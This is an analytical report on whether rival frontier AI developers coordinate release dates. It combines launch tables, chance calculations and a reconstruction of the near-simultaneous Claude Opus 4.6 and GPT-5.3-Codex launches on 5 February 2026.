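# Simultaneous releases of frontier AI models and whether developers coordinate their timing

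## What counts as a simultaneous release, and what counts as coordination?

On 5 February 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, respectively, within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). Both are large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and then write, code and carry out tasks on request. Rival companies might agree to release models at nearly the same time, they might do so by chance, or one might match the other's timing against its wishes. From outside, these cases would look much the same.

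A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it comes out. Its release date is the first day the general public or paying customers can use it. A simultaneous release occurs when two or more developers release frontier models on the same calendar day, and a release cluster occurs when three or more do so within seven days.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists just eight developers that were at or near the frontier between 2023 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Mistral AI in France. Only the five American companies have ever held the lead.

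### Which date is the release date?

A model can have several release dates. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recommends recording four for each model: when it is announced, when hosted access begins (customers use the model over the internet while it runs on the developer's servers), when the weights are published (the trained parameters, which anyone can then download), and when a particular user can run it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and opened hosted access immediately, but published the weights eleven days later. OpenAI published the weights of the largest version of GPT-2, an early model, 264 days after announcing it.

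Kimi K3 opened for hosted access on 16 July, its release date under the definition above, and its weights came out on 27 July. If a rival had also launched on 27 July, the two releases would be simultaneous by the weights date but eleven days apart by the hosted-access date. Anyone who can pick whichever date fits has up to sixteen ways to find a match between two models, so a count of coincidences means little unless the person counting chose which date to use beforehand.

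A limited preview is not a release, even if it draws a lot of attention. For example, on 7 April 2026 Gerstenhaber (2026), a vice president at Google Cloud, announced that a select group of its customers could use Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model.

### How a model reaches the public

Developers first pre-train a frontier model on enormous quantities of text and other data. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers, test it, and repeat the process until they are satisfied with the results. They then build it into a product, adding features such as a chat interface and filters against harmful requests. The company can use the model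 internally well before anyone else sees it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes one round of testing for both. The company took snapshots of the model during training and ran most of the evaluations itself. It also gave versions to outside testers, whose findings informed the launch decision. One tester was METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, which had access for ten business days. The two releases share the same weights. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 available to everyone, with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 available to vetted users.

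Outside testing often seems to fit into whatever time the company allows, rather than determining the launch date. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, lists the access times that developers and testers have published. An AI model gathered much of the data, with human spot checks, so individual figures deserve some caution, and many developers disclose nothing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had access to Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations.

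Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model twelve days after Apollo received that first version. A developer can also leave a tester out altogether. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

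Pre-training determines the earliest season in which a model can launch, and after that the developer largely chooses the date. The developer has to decide when to stop post-training, because another month would usually improve the model a little. A bad result late in testing can delay the launch. For a hosted model, the last step, opening access, takes little more than a change of settings and a blog post, so a company can move it by a day or even an hour. Server capacity, a booked event and partners' preparations are harder to move, especially to an earlier date.

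### Who learns the date early

Those partners and the testers are the outsiders most likely to know the release date in advance. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, a page that also indexes METR's evaluation reports, dates the GPT-5 report 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. The report on o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, also carries the launch date. Publishing on launch day would be hard without advance notice. Not every report came out that quickly, and the one on GPT-4o appeared almost three months after launch. Testers also work under terms that restrict what they can disclose. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

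Cloud companies and software platforms prepare their own announcements and sometimes publish them too early. In August 2025 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, published details of GPT-5 and its four variants before OpenAI had launched it, then took the page down, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT-5 leaks, hinting at better math and coding abilities* (2025). GitHub had plainly finished its announcement before the launch. ITdaily guessed that GitHub was under an embargo, which is a promise not to publish before a set hour, and had misread it. Developers also brief journalists under embargoes.

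Some of these partners serve several rivals. Amazon's cloud service sells OpenAI's models alongside Amazon's own and those of Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Google's cloud business carried Anthropic's April preview while Google was selling Gemini, a direct competitor, and the job title of the executive who announced the preview includes the word "Gemini". A release date could therefore reach a competitor through a partner without the two developers talking to each other, though none of this is evidence that a partner has passed one on.

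### Five ways to land on the same day

Take two invented developers, Alder and Birch, whose flagship models come out on the same Thursday.

Two companies could release models on the same day by chance. If each makes six releases a year, on random working days and without knowing the other's plans, there are 36 pairs of releases a year, each with about a 1 in 250 chance of falling on the same day. The companies would then share a release date roughly once every seven years. A single shared date is therefore weak evidence of anything other than chance. If shared dates occur much more often than chance predicts and cluster around conferences or government decisions, a common cause becomes the better explanation.

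A common cause is an outside event that moves several developers' dates at once. For example, a government office reviewing both models might clear them on Wednesday afternoon, and Alder and Birch might each launch the next morning without considering the other. Their response to a delay would distinguish this from rivalry. If the review ran a week late, both launches would move by a week, but if a technical problem delayed only Alder, Birch would still launch on Thursday because its choice of date didn't depend on Alder.

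In a reactive release, Birch times its launch in response to Alder's. Birch has had its model ready for two weeks and has told its partners to expect it next Tuesday. On Wednesday, a cloud company mistakenly posts Alder's announcement a day early, and Birch's managers move their own launch up to Thursday. The two companies have no agreement, and Alder would much rather have had the day to itself. The evidence to look for is a late schedule change by one company soon after news of the other's plans.

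In tacit coordination, companies hold back their releases without communicating, each relying on the other to keep waiting. Suppose Alder and Birch both finish their models in June. Either could win customers by launching immediately, but each expects the other to respond at once, leaving both with the expense of another round of releases. So both wait. In September, Alder decides to wait no longer and launches on a Thursday. Birch no longer has a reason to wait, so it launches that afternoon. An observer who saw only that day's launches couldn't distinguish this from a reactive release. The difference is that both companies held finished models over the summer, although each stood to gain by launching first.

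Idle models can have other explanations, though, such as a shortage of servers or a failed safety test. In the economic model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a company may also delay its entry to free-ride on its rivals' experimentation and learn from what goes wrong for them. Such a company delays out of self-interest, without any mutual restraint. It would probably keep watching for a while after a rival's launch, whereas the Birch of this example follows within hours.

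If the two chief executives had instead spoken by telephone in June and promised each other to wait until that Thursday in September, this would be explicit coordination, which means an agreement or understanding, public or secret, about what each will do. The idle summer and the launch dates would be the same as in the tacit version, so even a long launch calendar can't distinguish the two. That requires evidence of the promise, such as a message, a witness or a public pledge. Economists and lawyers use the term parallel conduct for similar behaviour by competitors, whether or not it rests on an agreement. Competition law has its own test for what an agreement is.

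Shared partners make the boundary harder to draw. If a cloud company accidentally reveals Alder's launch date to Birch and Birch acts on it, Birch's launch is reactive. If Alder and Birch trade dates through the cloud company at Alder's initiative, and both keep to the dates they exchanged, they have coordinated explicitly through a go-between. A simultaneous release can also have more than one cause. For example, both companies may choose the same week because of a conference and the same day because of rivalry.

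### Date, conditions and pace

Besides the release day, Alder and Birch could coordinate on the conditions for a launch, meaning the tests a model must pass and the safeguards it must have before anyone outside the company may use it. They could also coordinate on pace, meaning how fast they develop more capable models.

Launch conditions are the most familiar of these matters because companies write them down. Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These documents set out how a developer plans to manage risks as its models improve. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) points out that existing frameworks govern whether to deploy or withhold a model, but not when to deploy it. It treats timing as a separate choice, since a developer whose model has already cleared the safety threshold might still give it first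 to the people who defend computer systems, so that they can patch weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

Public appeals about the pace of AI development include *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites both. Slower development may well lead to later releases, but it need not, because a company can slow its training and still rush to release the model it has.

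Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, agree that neither will release a model until outside testers have had it for 20 business days. Alder hands its model over on 2 March 2026 and launches on 30 March. Birch hands its model over on 1 June and launches at the end of the month. Both have kept the agreement, but their launches are three months apart. Neither has slowed its development, since each can train a successor at full speed while the testers work and use that successor in-house as soon as it runs.

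Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had two internal models it did not plan to release publicly, and Commey describes an internal-only research model at OpenAI. Such models can still add to their developers' capabilities, so a period with few public releases is poor evidence that development has slowed.

An agreement on release conditions can still affect release dates. If Alder and Birch had happened to finish their models in the same week, the 20-day rule would have delayed both equally, and they would have been released together. An observer who knew only the launch dates could easily conclude that the two developers had agreed on the date.

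## How often do rival frontier models launch together, and how much is chance?

On eight days between 1 July 2025 and 13 August 2026, two of the world's eight leading AI developers both launched a language model. Given how often these companies launch, chance alone would produce about six such days. Leaving out the weaker models cuts the count from eight to four or two, depending on which models qualify.

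### The launches since July 2025

Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes a release date and a capability score for each model. The score combines results from many standard tests, and the best models' scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch's dates mostly match the companies' own records. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) gives the same day as Epoch for all nine Claude launches between October 2025 and August 2026. The table also includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which is missing from Epoch's list. xAI opened it to business customers on 19 November 2025, according to the company's *Release Notes* (2025).

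The table covers OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini and Gemma), Meta (Muse Spark) and xAI (Grok), plus Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek, the three Chinese developers with the highest scores by August 2026. It includes every language model from these eight developers that Epoch scored, even small ones. Models that a company launched on the same day count as one release.

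Many of the models in the table are not frontier models. A dagger marks each model that scored within seven points of the best one then available, a gap equal to about half a year of progress. Epoch's scores end on 13 August 2026, so later models have no daggers. The table is also less complete after that date, because it lists only launches with an exact date in a company's notes or a news report. The table joins overlapping clusters into one.

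| Month | Releases, by day | Same-day pairs | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2025 | 9 Grok 4†; 12 Kimi K2†; 25 Qwen3-235B† | | |
| Aug 2025 | 5 Claude Opus 4.1†, gpt-oss†; 7 GPT-5† | 5: Anthropic, OpenAI | |
| Sep 2025 | 19 Grok 4 Fast†; 24 Qwen3-Max†; 25 Gemini 2.5 Flash (update)†; 29 Claude Sonnet 4.5†, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp† | 29: Anthropic, DeepSeek | 19–29 Sep, five developers |
| Oct 2025 | 7 GPT-5 Pro†; 15 Claude Haiku 4.5 | | |
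| Nov 2025 | 6 Kimi K2 Thinking†; 13 GPT-5.1†; 18 Gemini 3 Pro†; 19 Grok 4.1 Fast (no score); 24 Claude Opus 4.5† | | 13–24 Nov, four developers |
| Dec 2025 | 1 DeepSeek-V3.2†; 11 GPT-5.2†; 17 Gemini 3 Flash† | | |
| Jan 2026 | 27 Kimi K2.5† | | |
| Feb 2026 | 5 Claude Opus 4.6†, GPT-5.3-Codex†; 16 Qwen 3.5 Plus; 17 Claude Sonnet 4.6†, Grok 4.20†; 19 Gemini 3.1 Pro†; 25 Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5: Anthropic, OpenAI; 17: Anthropic, xAI | 16–19 Feb, four developers |
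| Mar 2026 | 3 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite; 5 GPT-5.4†; 17 GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano; 31 Qwen 3.6 Plus | | |
| Apr 2026 | 2 Gemma 4; 8 Muse Spark†; 14 Qwen 3.6 35B; 16 Claude Opus 4.7†; 17 Grok 4.3 Beta; 20 Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6 Max; 23 GPT-5.5†; 24 DeepSeek-V4-Pro; 27 Qwen 3.6 Flash | 20: Moonshot AI, Alibaba | 14–27 Apr, six developers |
| May 2026 | 5 GPT-5.5 Instant; 19 Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Max; 28 Claude Opus 4.8† | 19: Google, Alibaba | |
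| Jun 2026 | 2 Qwen3.7-Plus; 9 Claude Fable 5†; 12 Kimi K2.7 Code; 30 Claude Sonnet 5† | | |
| Jul 2026 | 8 Grok 4.5; 9 GPT-5.6†, Muse Spark 1.1; 16 Kimi K3†; 21 Gemini 3.6 Flash; 24 Claude Opus 5†; 31 DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9: OpenAI, Meta | 8–9 Jul, three developers; 31 Jul–5 Aug, three developers |
| Aug 2026 (to 13th) | 2 Qwen 3.8 Max†; 5 Muse Spark 1.2; 12 Grok 4.6†; 13 Gemini 3.7 Flash†, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13: Google, DeepSeek | 12–13 Aug, three developers |
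| Sep 2026 | 1 Claude Fable 5.1; 22 Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna; 28 Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22: Anthropic, OpenAI | First week (see below) |
| Oct 2026 | 7 Claude Haiku 5.5 | | |
| Nov 2026 | 10 Gemini 4 Carbon; 12 Gemini 4 Hydrogen; 18 Gemini 4 Neon | | |

The November dates come from Google's notes for software developers, as reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

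If both models in a pair must carry a dagger, four of the eight pairs up to 13 August remain: 5 August and 29 September 2025, and 5 and 17 February 2026. With a limit of five points instead of seven, only the two February pairs remain. The August 2025 pair is excluded because gpt-oss, OpenAI's set of open-weight models, scored almost seven points below the best model at the time. DeepSeek's model of 29 September misses the five-point limit by only a hundredth of a point, so relying on any one threshold would be unwise.

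The ninth pair launched on 22 September 2026, after Epoch's scores end. Schoon (2026) reported both launches that day in *Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol & Luna both launch today*, and Nolan (2026) wrote in *What AI slowdown?* that they came within hours of each other. Anthropic and OpenAI account for three of the nine pairs.

The busiest cluster ran from 14 to 27 April 2026, when six of the eight developers launched something. The best-known is probably the early September cluster, which The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) described as four models in 72 hours, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) also placed the four in one week. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but at first opened it only to a limited set of organisations, and paying customers were to get it "in the coming days", according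 to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The other three companies' launches form a cluster even if OpenAI's is excluded.

### Wrong dates and launches that never happened

Anyone who builds such a table from web searches will get a different one, because some sites give the wrong launch dates. An error of a day or two can create or remove a match. One blog puts the launches of 5 February 2026 on 7 February. Product Hunt, a site where companies showcase new products, lists Gemini 3 under 19 November 2025, a day late. Grok 4.1 Fast launched on 19 November, so a count based on Product Hunt would include a false match between Google and xAI.

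Some sources give the wrong launch date because they date a different event. xAI announced Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which tracks changes to company websites. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* page gives a release date of 21 August, presumably when Google's own customers could first use the model. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language models, dates Claude Fable 5 to 1 July 2026. Anthropic had launched it on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July.

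Previews also make the count depend on which date is used. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026), but Epoch dates the release to 9 July. With the preview date, GPT-5.6 would no longer count as a match with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

Other pages describe events that never took place. PixelMind AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6* was online by May 2026 and described a launch "today", about four months before OpenAI announced any GPT-6 model. Inferse's *AI Innovation Surges as OpenAI, Google, and Others Unveil Cutting-Edge Models* (2026) is dated 7 October 2026 but presents OpenAI's video model Sora and an improved GPT-4 Turbo, both from early 2024, as new. It looks like an old article with a new date.

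"Same day" headlines also do not always describe two model launches. On 2 November 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026) that new flagships from OpenAI and Anthropic had surfaced on the same day. Both were leaks. Users had spotted GPT-6.2 Astra in their usage records, and someone had found the name Claude Mythos 5.5 in Anthropic's code. The article also treated Gemini 4 Carbon as already out, eight days before the release date in Google's developer notes, so the table's date for Carbon may be too late. A month earlier, *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (吕, 2026) had paired Claude Haiku 5.5 with an OpenAI launch on 7 October. OpenAI's news that day was mainly a new interface for GPT-6, which it had already released, so the table does not list a pair for that date.

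Even a correct date depends on the time zone. Axios's *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that Elon Musk unveiled Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July 2025, when it was already Thursday in Europe. Beijing is 15 hours ahead of California in summer, so a model released in Beijing on Thursday morning comes out on Wednesday evening in San Francisco. Three of the nine pairs in the table match an American company with a Chinese one, and any of them might no longer qualify if both launches were dated in the same time zone.

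### What chance predicts

Two companies with six launches a year each would share a launch date by chance roughly once every seven years. Coincidences become much more common with more companies, because any two of them can launch on the same day.

Take five developers with six launches each, spread at random over 250 working days. Five developers form ten pairs, each with 36 combinations of launches that could fall on the same day. The expected number of same-day pairs in a year is therefore

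10 × 36 / 250 = 1.44.

The chance of at least one shared date in a year is about 76%. Each of the 360 combinations has a 249/250 chance of falling on different dates, and the chance that all of them do is 249/250 multiplied by itself 360 times, or about 0.24. Companies tend to avoid Mondays and Fridays, though. If every launch fell between Tuesday and Thursday, there would be only about 150 possible days, the expected number of shared dates would rise to 2.4, and the chance of at least one would rise to 91%.

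The real companies launch more often than this. From 1 July 2025 to 13 August 2026 the table has 11 release days each for OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, nine for Google, seven for xAI, six for Moonshot AI, five for DeepSeek and three for Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic alone give 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. Adding up all 28 pairs of developers gives 1,703, and the period has 293 weekdays, so the expected number of same-day pairs is 1,703 / 293, or 5.8. The same sum for narrower sets of launches gives:

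| Launches counted | Release days | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs in the table | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, eight developers | 63 | 5.8 | 8 | 23% |
| All, five American developers | 41 | 2.2 | 4 | 18% |
| Within seven points of the best model | 38 | 2.0 | 4 | 15% |
| Within five points of the best model | 24 | 0.7 | 2 | 16% |

The actual number is higher than the expected one in every row, but never by a surprising amount. The rows share many of the same launches, so they shouldn't count as four separate pieces of evidence.

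Clusters of launches also look close to what chance would produce. If each company's launches fell at random over the whole period, about 7% of all seven-day stretches would contain launches by three or more of the eight developers. In the table, 35 of the 403 possible stretches (9%) do.

Among other simplifications, this model treats all weekdays alike, but 46 of the 63 launches fell between Tuesday and Thursday, and all 11 of OpenAI's fell on a Tuesday or a Thursday. Assuming that every launch fell on one of those three days would raise the expected number to 9.6, more than the table shows, but this overcorrects because 17 launches fell on other days. Using each company's actual mix of weekdays gives 5.6 for all eight developers. This is slightly less than before because some developers favor different days. xAI prefers Wednesdays, and DeepSeek mostly launches on Mondays and Fridays. For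 the five American companies, the expected number rises from 2.2 to 2.7.

The model also assumes a steady pace of releases, but the pace picked up. The table has 21 release days in the second half of 2025 and 42 in the following seven and a half months. Calculating the two periods separately raises the expected number of pairs for all eight developers to 6.1. None of the eight launched anything between 17 December and 27 January, which concentrates releases a little more on the remaining days. Conferences and government decisions could also concentrate releases, and the model doesn't account for them. Most of these corrections bring the number expected by chance closer to the eight pairs in the table.

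Anthropic and OpenAI are the best candidate in the table for something other than luck. By 12 November 2026, Anthropic had 15 release days and OpenAI had at least 13, over 358 weekdays. About half a shared date would be expected by chance, and they had three. The probability of three or more by chance is about 2%, or 4% after allowing for the weekdays they prefer. Both figures overstate the evidence against chance, because this pair draws attention for its coincidences, and the most striking of ten pairs of American companies would tend to look unlikely even if all the timing were random. Any OpenAI launch missing from the autumn list would also raise the expected number slightly, and one of the three matches involves gpt-oss, which was well behind the frontier.

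The time of day of a launch adds information beyond the date. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026. If two companies launch on the same day, each at a random moment in an eight-hour window, the chance that they launch within 15 minutes of each other is about 6%. Under that assumption, launching minutes apart is a much rarer coincidence than sharing a date. But if both companies habitually launch at the same hour, the time of day adds very little information.

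Some same-day launches could be deliberate even if the total is close to what chance would produce. For all eight developers, there would have to be at least 11 same-day pairs before the probability of random timing producing that many fell below 5%. Two or three of the eight matches could therefore easily have been deliberate. If companies agreed to avoid each other's launch dates, there would be fewer matches, and this kind of count would be even less likely to reveal the agreement.

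### How crowded the calendar is

More frequent launches also make near misses more common. ARK Invest, an asset manager that invests in technology companies, put the median gap between releases at 37.5 days in 2023 and 11 days in early 2026. These figures depend on which models ARK counted, but Epoch's dates allow a rough check. For all scored models from the same eight developers, the median gap between launch days was 18 days in 2023 and 7.5 in the first quarter of 2026. For models within seven points of the best, it was 29 days in 2023, counting from GPT-4's launch in March, and 12 in early 2026. ARK's 11 days is therefore plausible for a fairly strict list. Under either rule the gap shrank by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 3.4 in ARK's figures, though the stricter figure for 2023 is based on only four launch days. Long gaps have also disappeared. The table has two of about six weeks,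 one in August and September 2025 and one around the New Year, but the longest between 27 January and 13 August 2026 was 18 days.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured the density of releases in a much wider market. They tracked 451 products from 41 developers each week between February 2024 and October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to the models of nearly every major developer. They mainly wanted to know how quickly a model loses its share of revenue once newer ones appear, so they needed to know when comparable rivals arrived. They counted a rival's model as comparable if it scored higher than the existing one on a combined benchmark index, or at most about 22% lower.

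By this measure, the four flagship models that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely each faced between 48 and 74 comparable rival releases while on sale, more than one every two weeks. GPT-4o faced the most, and OpenAI itself released 19 successors to it over the same period. Models in the top tenth for capability arrived about 11 times a year.

The economists wanted to compare these busy periods with quiet ones, but in the whole panel they found only three calendar windows in which no frontier model on sale faced a comparable rival release within two weeks. Readers therefore learn very little from a headline saying that one company launched "days after" a competitor, since almost any launch date would have been days after somebody's. Quiet periods are scarce partly because the field is wide. With 41 developers and a generous definition of "comparable", the OpenRouter data has far fewer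 quiet weeks than the table of eight.

Two other figures from the study suggest that releases bunch together more than they would by chance. Models in the top quarter for capability came out at an average rate of 0.54 a week, but only 24% of weeks had any such release. If releases at that rate were independent, about 42% of weeks would have had at least one. Much of the bunching may come from individual companies, because the study counts each version of a model separately and developers often launch two or three versions at once.

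Anthropic, which had the largest revenue on the marketplace in 106 of 116 weeks, released eight of the 30 frontier models in the main sample. They came out a median of one week after a rival's frontier release. If rivals' 22 releases had been spread randomly over the 116 weeks, the median gap would have been between three and four weeks. Anthropic may have been timing its releases to respond to competitors, but eight releases are too few to rule out chance.

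## Why do rivals launch within hours of each other without an agreement?

A company can launch within minutes of a rival without any agreement if it has a model ready and learns or guesses when the rival will launch. Counting shared dates can't show whether this happened on a particular day, but there is enough reporting on a few launches to reconstruct what each company did. The best documented are probably the two launches on 5 February 2026.

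### The morning of 5 February 2026

TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and that Anthropic then moved its launch up by 15 minutes. Accounts of the gap between the launches vary. Tech Brew's *A heated rivalry* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex arrived "less than an hour" after Claude Opus 4.6. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* reports that OpenAI timed its announcement for exactly the same moment as Anthropic's, but it wrongly gives the day as Wednesday instead of Thursday. Deep News' *AI Programming Battle Ignites as OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Launch New Models* is worded so similarly to the OODA Loop piece that both probably summarise the same article and so count as one source.

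A time-stamped post helps to establish how far apart the launches were. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, HellsMaddy (2026) linked to Anthropic's announcement at 5:38:53 p.m. The archived thread has no time zone, but if the clock ran on Universal Time, it was 9:38 a.m. in California, which fits the reported schedule. New York or California time would put the post hours after the reported launch, and programmers usually share this kind of news within minutes. Anthropic's page was therefore probably online about six minutes before the reported 9:45. If OpenAI launched at ten as planned, the launches were about 21 minutes apart, which is compatible with Tech Brew's account but not with "exactly the same moment".

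Two San Francisco companies could easily both choose to launch at 10 a.m. without knowing each other's plans. That is 1 p.m. in New York and 6 p.m. in London, so reporters on both sides of the Atlantic can still write about the launch that day.

The Super Bowl may also explain why both launches fell in the same week. Both companies were due to advertise during the game, the American football final, on Sunday 8 February. Either might have wanted a new model out before tens of millions of people saw its name, though this is a guess about motives. If so, the shared Thursday is much less remarkable, because Mondays and Fridays are unpopular for launches and two companies choosing at random from the other three weekdays would pick the same one about a third of the time.

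Anthropic's move from 10:00 to 9:45 is harder to explain as a coincidence, because a 15-minute change has no obvious purpose except to launch before someone else. Anthropic could only have done that deliberately if it knew or suspected when OpenAI would launch.

### How each side could have known

It was easier for OpenAI to learn Anthropic's launch date than the reverse. Anthropic made Opus 4.6 available that day on its own site, through its programming interface and on all major cloud platforms, so people at several other companies presumably knew the date in advance. There were also public rumors. DeepakNess' *Claude Opus 4.6 is here* followed a post by the same blogger the day before the launch, which quoted a Reddit post and said the model might be coming soon. GPT-5.3-Codex opened only in OpenAI's own coding products, with access through the programming interface to follow, so fewer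 outsiders needed to know about it.

Anthropic would most likely learn a rival's launch hour from the press. A reporter whom both companies have briefed under embargo knows both launch hours. The reporter could give away one company's hour by asking the other's press office about the news, even while keeping the details secret.

OpenAI's later launches suggest that some people outside the company know the timing in advance. Its president, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters on GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). In September, Axios published its story on GPT-6 Astra 19 seconds after 11 a.m. Pacific time. Axios must have written the story beforehand, so at least one newsroom knew the launch time. This isn't evidence that a reporter tipped off Anthropic in February.

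OODA Loop and Deep News both wrote as if OpenAI had also chosen its day in response to Anthropic. Latent Space's *OpenAI and Anthropic go to war* (2026) said anyone who believed in "sheer coincidence" was underestimating the rivalry. That is an inference from the two companies' hostility during the rest of the week. On Monday OpenAI released a Mac app for Codex, its coding agent and a direct competitor to Anthropic's Claude Code. On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had hired a safety researcher from Anthropic. On Wednesday Anthropic unveiled its Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT, and Altman called Anthropic an "authoritarian company". Fortune (2026) described a contest over model performance that had spread to brand, trust and safety.

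OpenAI's launch of Frontier, a platform that businesses use to build and manage AI agents, could also point to a late change. It came on Thursday, a few hours before the two models, and a company free to choose its dates might have given each product its own day. But OpenAI sometimes bundles its launches. When it released GPT-5.6 in July, it also merged Codex into its desktop app, introduced an agent called ChatGPT Work and retired its Atlas browser, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. A launch with that many parts would be hard to move at a day's notice.

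A reactive release is a good explanation for the last 15 minutes and a plausible one for the day. An agreement is a poor explanation, because Anthropic's early start would have immediately broken any arrangement to share the hour, and the two companies had fought over nearly everything else that week.

### What fifteen minutes can buy

Being first mattered in February because it affected the comparisons each company could make. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, OpenAI's existing coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 64.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%. At 9:45, Anthropic could say that Opus 4.6 led OpenAI's best available model by 1.4 points, but it trailed by almost 12 once GPT-5.3-Codex was out. Constellation Research noted in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex*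 (2026) that Anthropic was still comparing its model with GPT-5.2 when OpenAI launched the successor.

If OpenAI had gone first, Anthropic's comparison would already have been outdated when it was published. So the company with the lower score wants to launch first, while it can still truthfully claim the lead. The company with the higher score loses little by going second, but it wants to follow as soon as possible because its rival gets the headlines while it waits. Two companies that reason this way will launch very close together without needing to consult each other. It helps if each has a fair idea of how good the other's model is.

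This explanation rests on one test, and customers care about other things. Latent Space thought that OpenAI had won on most benchmarks but that Anthropic had won more publicity that day, largely because it announced so many features at once. It also warned that outsiders' first-day reactions were probably biased or superficial. If so, the 15 minutes may have mattered more for the two companies' marketing than for customers choosing a model.

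The pressure to launch at all is easier to measure. Zhang and colleagues found in OpenRouter data that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within about 12 weeks. They defined frontier models as those in the top tenth for capability at release, and started counting from each model's fourth week on sale to allow customers time to adopt it. After 20 weeks the median frontier model had lost three quarters of its share, and after a year it had about 4% of that share left.

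The model itself doesn't get any worse over those weeks. Its weights are fixed, so it answers a question as well as it did on the first day, but buyers compare it with whatever else is on sale. In the economists' demand model, the share of an unchanged product shrinks at a rate equal to

sensitivity of demand to capability × growth in rivals' capability,

with larger rivals counting for more. Newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the share that a model lost. A developer that stops launching therefore loses customers at the speed at which its competitors improve.

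This measures a share of a market that is growing very quickly. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so a model that was still on sale after a year earned roughly as much as before. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by changing one line of text. Large companies with negotiated contracts are absent from the data and probably switch more slowly. In programming, which makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, the half-life is even shorter, at nine weeks. For role-play it is seven months, and for translation the researchers found no decline. The February launches were mainly a contest for programmers, the customers who switch fastest.

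In the regression, a frontier model loses about 7% of its remaining share each week. If a finished model loses its appeal just as quickly while it waits to go on sale, postponing the launch by a week reduces the share it would have had by about 7%, and postponing it by a day reduces it by 1%. A fifteen-minute delay makes practically no difference. This decline is a strong reason to launch soon and often, but it can't explain why companies race over minutes. Companies that do so must care about publicity, or simply about beating each other.

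### Back from the summer holidays

The launches of early September 2026 were spread over days. Altman explained their timing to the business news channel CNBC by saying that everyone was back from their summer holidays.

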